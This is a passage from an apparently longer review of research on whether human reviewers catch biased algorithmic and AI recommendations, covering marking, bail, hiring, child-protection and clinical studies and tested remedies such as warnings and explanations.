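Hiring experiments rarely have a correct answer to compare decisions with. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a marking task in which the correct answer was easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise, a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the pupil's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the exercise deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. Others saw one right answer, so it deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked for the teacher's own mark.

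The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the correct one. The original mark was 3 points out in every case.

| Original mark | Average error if it came from a colleague | Average error if it came from AI | Difference, adjusted for teachers' characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

After a harsh mark, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label based on the adjusted difference, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. After a lenient mark, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis of both groups did find that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

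The teachers had a bigger problem than the label. On average, their marks were still about half as far off as a colleague's harsh mark, and even further off after a lenient one. They had the correct answers in front of them, so difficulty can't fully explain the errors. Many seem to have treated the existing mark as a starting point and moved only part of the way from it.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically account for much of the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average, even when the AI's mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

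This experiment measures error, not bias between groups, because teachers saw no information about the pupil's background. If a marking system were too harsh on one group of pupils and too lenient on another, the results suggest that teachers would leave much of both errors uncorrected. The experiment can't show whether they would also correct a harsh mark less readily for some pupils. Two of its three researchers registered a trial to test this, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026). The plan was to give 3,000 teachers a handwritten script under randomly chosen pupils' names. A third of the teachers would mark it alone, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The trial was due to end in July 2026.

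### Advice that counts for more against some people

Even when advice improves decisions overall, people may use it differently for different groups. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen asked 554 Americans recruited online to estimate whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, by missing a court date or getting arrested again. The 500 defendants were real, and the researchers knew what each had done. Every participant judged 25 of them from a short profile that included race and gender. About half also saw a risk score from a model that used neither. The researchers paid participants by a formula that rewards honest estimates:

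reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 if the defendant kept to the terms and 0.36 if the defendant broke them.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. It closed about the same share of the gap between their accuracy and the model's for Black defendants as for white defendants.

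When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced them more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). This 26% difference is the headline result. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. Higher scores raised the estimate by about 7.7 percentage points for a Black defendant and 6.4 points for a white one, a difference of just over 1 point.

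Participants also went above the score for 30% of the Black defendants they judged and 22% of the white ones. Race did not significantly predict departures from the score once Green and Chen allowed for age, criminal record and type of offence. Black defendants in the sample had more prior arrests and convictions on average. The score already included these, and participants apparently counted them again. People who don't know what a score already includes can therefore add a disparity without reacting to race.

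*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the same pattern in a larger experiment. The 1,156 participants each judged 40 defendants, with the risk score presented in one of five ways or not at all. In all five formats, a score that raised the estimate of a defendant's risk had more influence if the defendant was Black, and the difference was significant in three. With the plain score, the influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones.

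The difference was smallest, at 0.07, when people made their own estimate before they saw the score and then revised it. Part of that improvement could come from how it was measured, because in this format Green and Chen compared people's final answers with their own first answers instead of with other people's. But the racial gap in how far people's estimates departed from the score, which avoids this problem, also fell, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

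The same experiment tested whether people rely more on predictions when they are better. Another 732 participants estimated whether borrowers would repay their loans. Across the two tasks, people saw predictions in ten combinations of task and format. In one, they followed the better predictions more closely. In three they followed them less closely, and in six there was no clear relationship. People who can't tell good predictions from bad ones are unlikely to know when to override a biased one.

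One explanation for uneven use of advice is selective acceptance, also called selective adherence, in which people take advice when it fits what they already believe. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a 2023 study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants did not follow algorithms in general, but were more likely to accept an algorithm's negative assessment of someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This would be especially bad for oversight, because a reviewer who shared a system's prejudice would accept its biased recommendations and correct only the errors that went the other way.

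Other studies found weaker evidence of selective acceptance. In the German experiment, people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores for one of the two jobs slightly more, and people with more negative feelings were slightly less likely to notice the bias. A scale of prejudice against Turkish managers predicted neither. Wilson and colleagues measured conscious beliefs and unconscious associations about race and status, and neither helped predict who would follow the recommendations. Their participants accepted bias that contradicted racial stereotypes about as readily as bias that confirmed them. Green and Chen's results fit selective acceptance, but double-counting criminal records could produce much of the same pattern. Green and Chen also didn't measure participants' beliefs about race.

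### When hiding gender from the system backfires

A system can correct reviewers' mistaken beliefs about a group only if it gives them some information about that group. But designers often remove protected characteristics, as the builders of the Commission's fair system did. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that removing them can leave decisions less equal.

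A hypothetical manager has to predict applicants' scores on a test. Men average 61 and women 59, but the manager believes the averages are 65 and 55. A system that ignores gender predicts 60 for everyone. The manager knows the system ignores gender, so takes 60 to be the average for men and women together. This matches what the manager already believed, so the manager's predictions stay at 65 and 55. A system that uses gender predicts 61 for men and 59 for women. If the manager gives equal weight to these predictions and to prior belief, the manager's new predictions are 63 and 57.

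| Gap between men and women | System ignores gender | System uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| System decides alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Manager decides with the system's help | 10 points | 6 points |

Removing gender makes the automatic decisions more equal and the manager's decisions less equal. It also makes the manager less accurate, with predictions that are 4 points out instead of 2. In general, when the system uses gender, the gap in the manager's predictions is

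w × believed gap + (1 − w) × real gap

where *w* is the weight the manager gives to prior belief. As the system learns from more data, a rational manager trusts it more, w shrinks and the gap approaches the real one.

The argument depends on how the manager reasons. A manager who averaged their own estimates with those of the system that ignores gender would move from 65 and 55 to 62.5 and 57.5, halving the gap to 5 points. The result also requires the manager's bias to come from a mistaken belief they are open to changing, not a dislike of women. Most importantly, the system's data must be sound. If women's recorded scores were too low because the markers were prejudiced, the manager would learn that prejudice from a system that used gender. Using gender may also be illegal, whatever its effect.

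Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people to guess how others had done in a short maths test, and collected 14,248 guesses. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw a separate average for each gender. Women had done better than men on the test, but participants who saw combined averages predicted that women had done worse, while those who saw separate averages made about equal predictions for men and women.

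The researchers call these results preliminary. They weighted the test-takers to reflect the group they came from, in which fewer women than men had a degree. When they instead compared men and women of similar age and education, participants with combined averages rated them about equally, and participants with separate averages rated the women higher. Separate averages brought the guesses closer to the truth but widened the gap between similar men and women. The participants had misjudged how education relates to maths scores for each gender, but they didn't think less of women who had the same profile as men. The experiment shows that the choice of inputs affects human decisions, but it only weakly supports the theory, which assumes a prejudiced belief that these participants didn't have.

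The Commission's experiment is another partial test. Its fair system carried no information about how Germans and Italians differ, and the professionals' preference for Germans persisted, as the theory predicts. Their preference for women should have persisted for the same reason, but it disappeared. Participants saw a table in which the fair system rated both gender and nationality as irrelevant. The gender rating is itself information about men and women, and it may have changed some minds, but the table can't explain why only one of the two preferences disappeared.

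### Why the results differ

Some of these researchers report deference to machines and others report aversion. On the scale of influence, their results conflict less than the labels suggest:

| Experiment | Rough influence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 0.1 | 55% chose the applicant with the much better grade, against an assumed 50% without advice |
| Goulas and colleagues, harsh mark from AI | 0.5 | 1.58 of 3 points of error remained, assuming that teachers would otherwise have given the correct mark |
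| Green and Chen, first experiment | 0.6 | Average that they reported |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias | 0.8 | 90% of shortlists favoured white candidates, against 49% without advice |

Every figure is between 0 and 1, so people moved towards the advice but not all the way. The same data look like deference when these people are compared with people who had no advice, and like aversion when they are compared with a reviewer who always follows the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues found both, since the generic system changed whom people favoured even though they ignored most of its recommendations.

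Differences between the tasks may explain the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time, near-identical candidates and no reason to prefer one over another. The Commission's professionals had a grade for each characteristic, so they could see why the system preferred someone and disagree. They had also just written down their own preferences, which the software then showed them in a table, and this probably encouraged them to stick to those preferences. Professional experience might also matter, but there is little evidence that it does. The teachers were professionals too, and they left about half of an obvious error in place. Among Wilson and colleagues' participants, hiring experience made no detectable difference.

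None of the experiments found reviewers who reliably resisted biased advice and accepted good advice. The best result came from the German slider experiment, where people corrected biased scores slightly more than unbiased ones. The conditions there were favourable because equally qualified applicants appeared on one screen with scores that plainly didn't match their qualifications. A recruiter who opens one application at a time can't make that comparison. Selective acceptance may make matters worse for some groups, but in these experiments it had less effect than reviewers' general tendency to follow the system's recommendations.

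Artificial tasks could exaggerate or understate the problem. No one's job or freedom depended on the decisions in these studies, and most participants were members of the public who may have put in little effort. A judge or recruiter can learn things that a short profile leaves out, such as what an applicant is like in person, which gives them better grounds to overrule a system. On the other hand, real reviewers get tired and have no list of correct answers to check against. Green and Chen's participants were paid for accuracy and still did worse than the score they were shown, so small financial incentives aren't enough to fix the problem.

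The largest omission from these experiments is the employer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals who took part in their experiment. They saw their role as representing the company, put its interests above their own view of fairness, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An anonymous online task has no manager who bought the system and expects staff to use it, so it may understate how closely people follow such a system at work.

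## What has human review done in real workplaces?

Employers and public agencies often record what their systems recommended and what their staff then decided, so researchers can study people who review recommendations as part of their jobs. Some of the results are more encouraging than laboratory results. Recruiters and child protection workers treated groups more equally than their systems would have alone, but judges in Kentucky treated them less equally. In all these studies, the researchers had to estimate what the system would have done alone, because people always made the final decisions.

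### Recruiters at a Danish job site

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, employs recruiters who search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex. They measured fairness with the ratio

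fairness ratio = share of women contacted / share of men contacted

Each share is the number of women or men contacted divided by the number whose CVs were online at the time. If recruiters contacted 70 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, for example, the ratio would be 0.7. Equal treatment would give a ratio of 1. To estimate the ratio for the system alone, Kaya and Bogers assumed that the company would have contacted as many candidates as the recruiters did, starting from the top of the system's ranking.

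| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies included | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | All | 0.699 |
| Recruiters, from the system's list | List used | 0.791 |
| Recruiters, by manual search only | List skipped | 0.813 |
| Recruiters, by manual search after seeing the list | List used | 0.876 |
| Recruiters, from the list and manual search combined | List used | 0.854 |

Every method favoured men, and the system favoured them most. The best test of review uses only the vacancies for which recruiters looked at the system's list. For these vacancies, the system's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the candidates recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791, where 1 means equal treatment. Review therefore closed just over a quarter of the gap.

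Kaya and Bogers also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people and software together did better than either alone. They give the difference between the combined method and manual search alone as 0.063, but that is the difference between manual search after seeing the list and manual search alone. The averages in their table for the combined method and manual search alone differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also decided when to skip the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The system's ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where they used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. Review did not cause that difference of 0.03. Differences between the vacancies could account for much of the 0.041, so seeing the list may have done little to make later searches fairer.

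The ratio also doesn't show whether anyone discriminated, because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If most vacancies were for electricians, a recruiter who ignored gender would still contact more men. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so it is unclear how recruiters would have corrected a gender gap. Kaya and Bogers think close attention helped. When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 for the candidates they saw in the results to 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. This fits the theory that hurried choices are more biased, but no experiment varied how much time recruiters had. The company also doesn't know who got the jobs.

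### Child protection workers in Pennsylvania

Since August 2016, child abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and uses public records about the family to predict new reports and removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

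Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared the workers' decisions with a rule that would investigate every child with a high score. The team had published an earlier version of this comparison, led by Cheng, before the county sent better data. These are the corrected figures for cases in which workers had a choice:

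| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the score alone would have meant investigating 58% of all children, more than the workers did, which could explain part of its larger gap. But investigating only the 26% of children in the category where dismissing a report needs a supervisor's approval would still have left a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' decisions were therefore probably less unequal than the score by this measure. Their decisions had also been less unequal before the score was introduced, so they mostly avoided adopting its disparity but did little to reduce their own.

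A larger gap could be fair if Black children in the county were at greater risk, but the data can't show whether they were. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so the outcome depends partly on the decision under study. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

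*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what workers did when the score was wrong. A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of the cases it marked that way by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When they investigated, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others.

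The workers could still read the original records and had heard the caller's account. They may never have noticed the fault, because anyone who read the correct records would tend to agree with the correct score. Reading the records protects families against a calculation error, but not necessarily against bias in the records themselves. If neighbours or teachers report Black families more readily, a worker who checks the family's history reads the same long list of reports that the model used. De-Arteaga and colleagues found little change in racial disparities after the county introduced the score.

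### A randomised trial in Colorado

The before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes in the county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five people met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. They could see a score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It used the family's history with the agency but not race or the content of the new report. The trial included 4,681 children. According to their notes, the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

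The teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, but seem to have chosen them better. Later hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the improvement in a combined index of harm was significant (p = 0.046). Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

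In this trial, unlike in Pennsylvania, people showed more racial bias than the system, and having its score corrected this bias. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similarly low one. With the score, the rates were about the same. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller.

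Grimon and Mills estimate that if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the score. The estimated gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income were all smaller when people used the score than when the score decided alone, although some of these differences were imprecise. Grimon and Mills also conclude that people using the score would protect children better than the score alone. Their estimates favour this conclusion, but the difference is not statistically significant under realistic assumptions, which they chose to favour the score.

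The teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. When they could see the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that relate events to the family's past. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, the teams had more time to consider what had changed. Consistent with this, the benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

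### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky judges decide whether an arrested person must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the risk score they used in 2011, which ran from 0 to 24. For example, a defendant got seven points if they were charged while another case was pending, and two for earlier misdemeanour convictions. Judges heard whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

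*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared decisions about these defendants before and after the law, using high-risk defendants to account for other changes over time. The law increased the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Risk scores don't explain this difference, because judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with identical scores after the law. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, due to Black defendants' higher average scores.

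Most of the difference arose because judges in different places responded differently to the law, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright accounted for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. For example, suppose two judges each hear 200 cases and ignore race. One releases half of all defendants without money bail, and the other releases 30%.

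| | White defendants | Released | Black defendants | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who often follows the recommendation | 190 | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| Judge who seldom follows it | 140 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Both judges | 330 | 137 (42%) | 70 | 23 (33%) |

Black defendants do worse overall because more of them face the stricter judge. A reviewer who looked at either judge's decisions alone would find no racial gap.

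The recommendation was less biased than the judges if being unbiased means treating people with equal scores equally. But people with equal scores may not pose equal risk, since criminal records partly reflect policing. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases, so the racial comparison measures the effect of the whole policy rather than of the recommendation alone. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimated that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. The estimate in the earlier version was 50%, and the new abstract does not mention race.

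Judges in Virginia had a risk score to help them sentence people convicted of serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that the judges systematically departed from its recommendations, which suggests they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, they were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to get high scores. An earlier version of the paper found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, with no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. Stevenson's summary of a lecture on the research, published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), also reports racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

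The results for age show why departing from a score is not always a mistake. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes the person less blameworthy. The score can't measure blame, so a comparison based only on reoffending would count this leniency as an error. Race can't justify departing from a score in the same way. In Virginia, neither the score nor the judges' decisions offered an unbiased standard for evaluating the other.

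### Why fieldwork can look better for review

Three of the workplaces allow a comparison of the system alone, people without it and people who used it:

| Measure | System alone | People without the system | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish recruiters: fairness ratio (1 is equal) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pennsylvania: how much more often Black children were investigated than white children | 17.9 points | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |
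| Kentucky: how much less often Black defendants avoided money bail than white defendants | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 9.3 points |

If advice had the same influence on decisions about every group, each figure in the last column would fall between the other two in its row, but none does. The differences in the first two rows are small enough that they could have other causes, such as the mix of vacancies in Denmark. The Kentucky gap is much larger than either the recommendation or the judges' earlier habits would have produced.

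Field results can look better than laboratory results partly because staff follow systems less closely than most laboratory participants do. People who mostly ignore a biased system will look fair by comparison, whether or not they have noticed its bias. In Pennsylvania, workers investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the score existed and 71% afterwards. If we treat the score as advice to investigate all of them, its influence was (71 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.3. The same calculation for Kentucky gives about 0.25 for white defendants and 0.13 for Black defendants. In three of the four laboratory experiments compared earlier, the influence was at least 0.5.

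Reviewers may also know things the system doesn't. Child protection workers hear the new report, which the Colorado score left out. The teams there knew this, and their training included cases in which they should disregard a high or low score. The workers in Pennsylvania could check the records that the faulty software had misread. Kentucky judges also hear case details that the score omits, and the doctors who chose patients for the health programme could draw on their own knowledge of the patients, but neither group's decisions became much fairer as a result. Extra information seems most useful when it bears directly on what the system gets wrong and reviewers know to look for it.

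Real consequences might make reviewers more careful than participants in an online experiment, but they can also encourage judges to be harsh. McKay explains that a judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The law's recommendation may have partly protected judges, because they could blame the legislature if a release went wrong. Albright suggests that judges felt less protected in counties with more Black defendants. The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody measured what judges feared.

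Child protection workers face a similar imbalance, because a child they leave at home may be hurt, so consequences alone can't explain why the courts did worse. The work was also organised differently. The Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision, and the Danish recruiters all worked for one company and used the same search software. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the fairness of their choices. Kentucky's judges are elected and work in separate counties, where each can decide how much weight to give a recommendation. There are too few workplaces here to prove that common procedures made the difference, but such procedures would have prevented the kind of gap that Albright found between judges.

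## Can reviewers be helped to catch more bias?

The workplaces where review went well also organised it differently, so the way reviewers work may matter as much as who they are. Researchers have tested four ways an employer might help reviewers catch bias: warning them about it, reminding them of their responsibility, showing them the reasons for a prediction and changing how a system words its advice. The results are easy to misread, because a reviewer who becomes suspicious of every recommendation will also catch more of the biased ones.

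### Catching more bias without judging better

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 recommendations, of which 20 are biased and 80 are sound. The reviewer overrides 6 of the biased ones and 8 of the sound ones. After a warning about bias, the reviewer overrides 12 of the biased ones and 24 of the sound ones. The warning has doubled the number of biased recommendations caught and tripled the number of mistaken overrides.

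Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates wariness from discernment. It assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of bias, which is stronger on average for biased recommendations, though the two kinds overlap. The reviewer overrides a recommendation when the impression passes a personal threshold. Warier reviewers have a lower threshold, while more discerning ones get impressions that overlap less. The measure of discernment is

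sensitivity = z(share of biased recommendations overridden) − z(share of sound recommendations overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who overrides both kinds at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0. In the example, sensitivity is −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76 before the warning and 0.25 + 0.52, or about 0.78, after it. The reviewer has become warier but is hardly better at telling the two kinds apart.

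| Reviewer | Biased ones overridden | Sound ones overridden | Sensitivity | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.76 | 22 |
| After the warning | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0.78 | 32 |
| If discernment had improved instead | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.53 | 16 |

Wariness can still be worthwhile. With the warning, reviewers reject 6 more biased recommendations but also 16 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a biased one does at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Wariness can also narrow the gap between groups if reviewers are even-handed when they judge alone, because they adopt less of the system's bias. But an employer could get much the same benefit by using the system less.

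### Warnings and reminders

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, report three experiments on warnings that allow this kind of comparison. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased, according to whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 images and was wrong about 10, all of which had the same 60:40 mix of colours.

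In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 80% of the advice was correct, told others that 20% was wrong, and gave the rest no figure. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that worked without advice. The table compares the images the AI got wrong with images that had the opposite mix of colours, which it got right.

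| Experiment | What participants got | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the opposite mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Advice, no figure | 29% | 5% |
| First | Advice, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| First | Advice, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second | Advice, no warning | about 30% | 6% |
| Second | Advice and a warning | 17% | 6% |
| Third | Advice, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| Third | Advice and a warning | 32% | 5% |
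| Third | No advice | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, people who knew about the AI's errors followed less of its bad advice and rejected hardly any more of its good advice, so they seemed better at telling the two apart. If we calculate sensitivity from these averages, it rises from about 2.2 to 2.6 in the first experiment (with the "20% wrong" message) and from 2.1 to 2.5 in the second. But in the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, it falls slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1, and the warning made no significant difference to errors while the AI was on. The warning had a clearer effect on people's decisions after the researchers switched the AI off.

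Vicente and Matute also conclude that stating a system's error rate is better than stating its accuracy. The averages point that way, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The students who were given neither figure guessed the error rate most accurately, at 22% against a true 17%, yet they followed the most bad advice. Knowing a system's error rate apparently isn't enough for people to recognise its individual errors.

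The task was also unusually easy to check. People without advice got nearly all of the disputed images right, so a warned participant could ignore the AI and look at the cells. A recruiter who distrusts a recommendation has no equally easy way to find the right answer. Even with this advantage, warned participants in the third experiment made about twice as many errors across the two mixes as people who worked without advice.

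In hiring decisions, which are harder, a warning led people to put in more effort but not to make better choices. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants and let participants see details about them. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

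| | Control | Error notice | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The error notice led people to open more of the detail pages for the first job, and to spend longer on the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot for the second. They rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, but did not choose more of the right applicants. An employer who judged the notice by reviewers' activity or confidence would therefore think it had worked. People who read the responsibility notice felt more responsible, but it did not significantly change how much they checked or whom they chose.

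The experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, because each group had only about 30 people and the average score was already above 4 out of 5. People who checked more also chose better, with correlations of up to 0.49, but careful people may simply do both. None of the applicants' ratings depended on race or gender, so the experiment tested whether people catch errors, not whether they catch discrimination.

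Warnings about discrimination itself have worked less well. Professionals in the Commission's experiment gave the biased system's grades as much weight as the fair system's, even after being warned that relying on the biased system might lead them to discriminate. A warning can also do harm when the system is fair. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. If an employer attaches the same warning to every system, the warning doesn't help reviewers tell which ones to distrust.

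An employer can instead try to make reviewers aware of their own stereotypes. Many workplace courses use an implicit association test, in which people press keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If someone is faster when "white" and "high status" share a key than when "Black" and "high status" do, the test counts this as an unconscious association between white people and high status. Wilson and colleagues used such a test in the hiring experiment in which people followed severely biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Some participants took the five-minute test before they screened CVs, and others took it afterwards.

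When participants took the test first, they selected about 13% more candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about status. They chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs and fewer Asian candidates for low-paid jobs. The University of Washington's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reported this as "bias dropped 13%", but the paper supports a weaker claim. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant overall effect on how participants' preferences differed between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, including those behind the 13%.

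The 13% is an average over all the conditions, including those with balanced recommendations or none, so it describes a general shift away from stereotypical choices and doesn't show that people became better at spotting biased advice. This shift helps when a system favours white candidates for well-paid jobs, but it pushes people further towards the system's bias when the system favours Black candidates for those jobs, as half of the biased systems in the experiment did for some participants. Because scores on the test did not predict decisions, Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of telling people about stereotypes might work as well, which would be cheaper than testing every recruiter.

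### Explanations and forms of advice

Showing reviewers how a system reached its answer might help them tell which recommendations to distrust. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants diagnosed real cases of sudden breathing failure, which could be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of those who saw an AI model's ratings also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

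Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The team also built deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

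In principle, the heatmaps could expose the fault by showing, for example, that the model was responding to low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. But a clinician had to understand what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place and conclude that the diagnosis was unreliable. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to look for bias. The researchers think that training or written explanations might work better.

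Heatmaps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

Another remedy is to tell reviewers less directly what to decide. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, the police. The researchers varied at random whether the summary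 described him as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants received no advice. Others saw the output of a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. They saw this output either as a prescriptive recommendation to call the police or send medical help, or as a descriptive flag showing only that the model had marked the call for risk of violence. The other calls had no flag.

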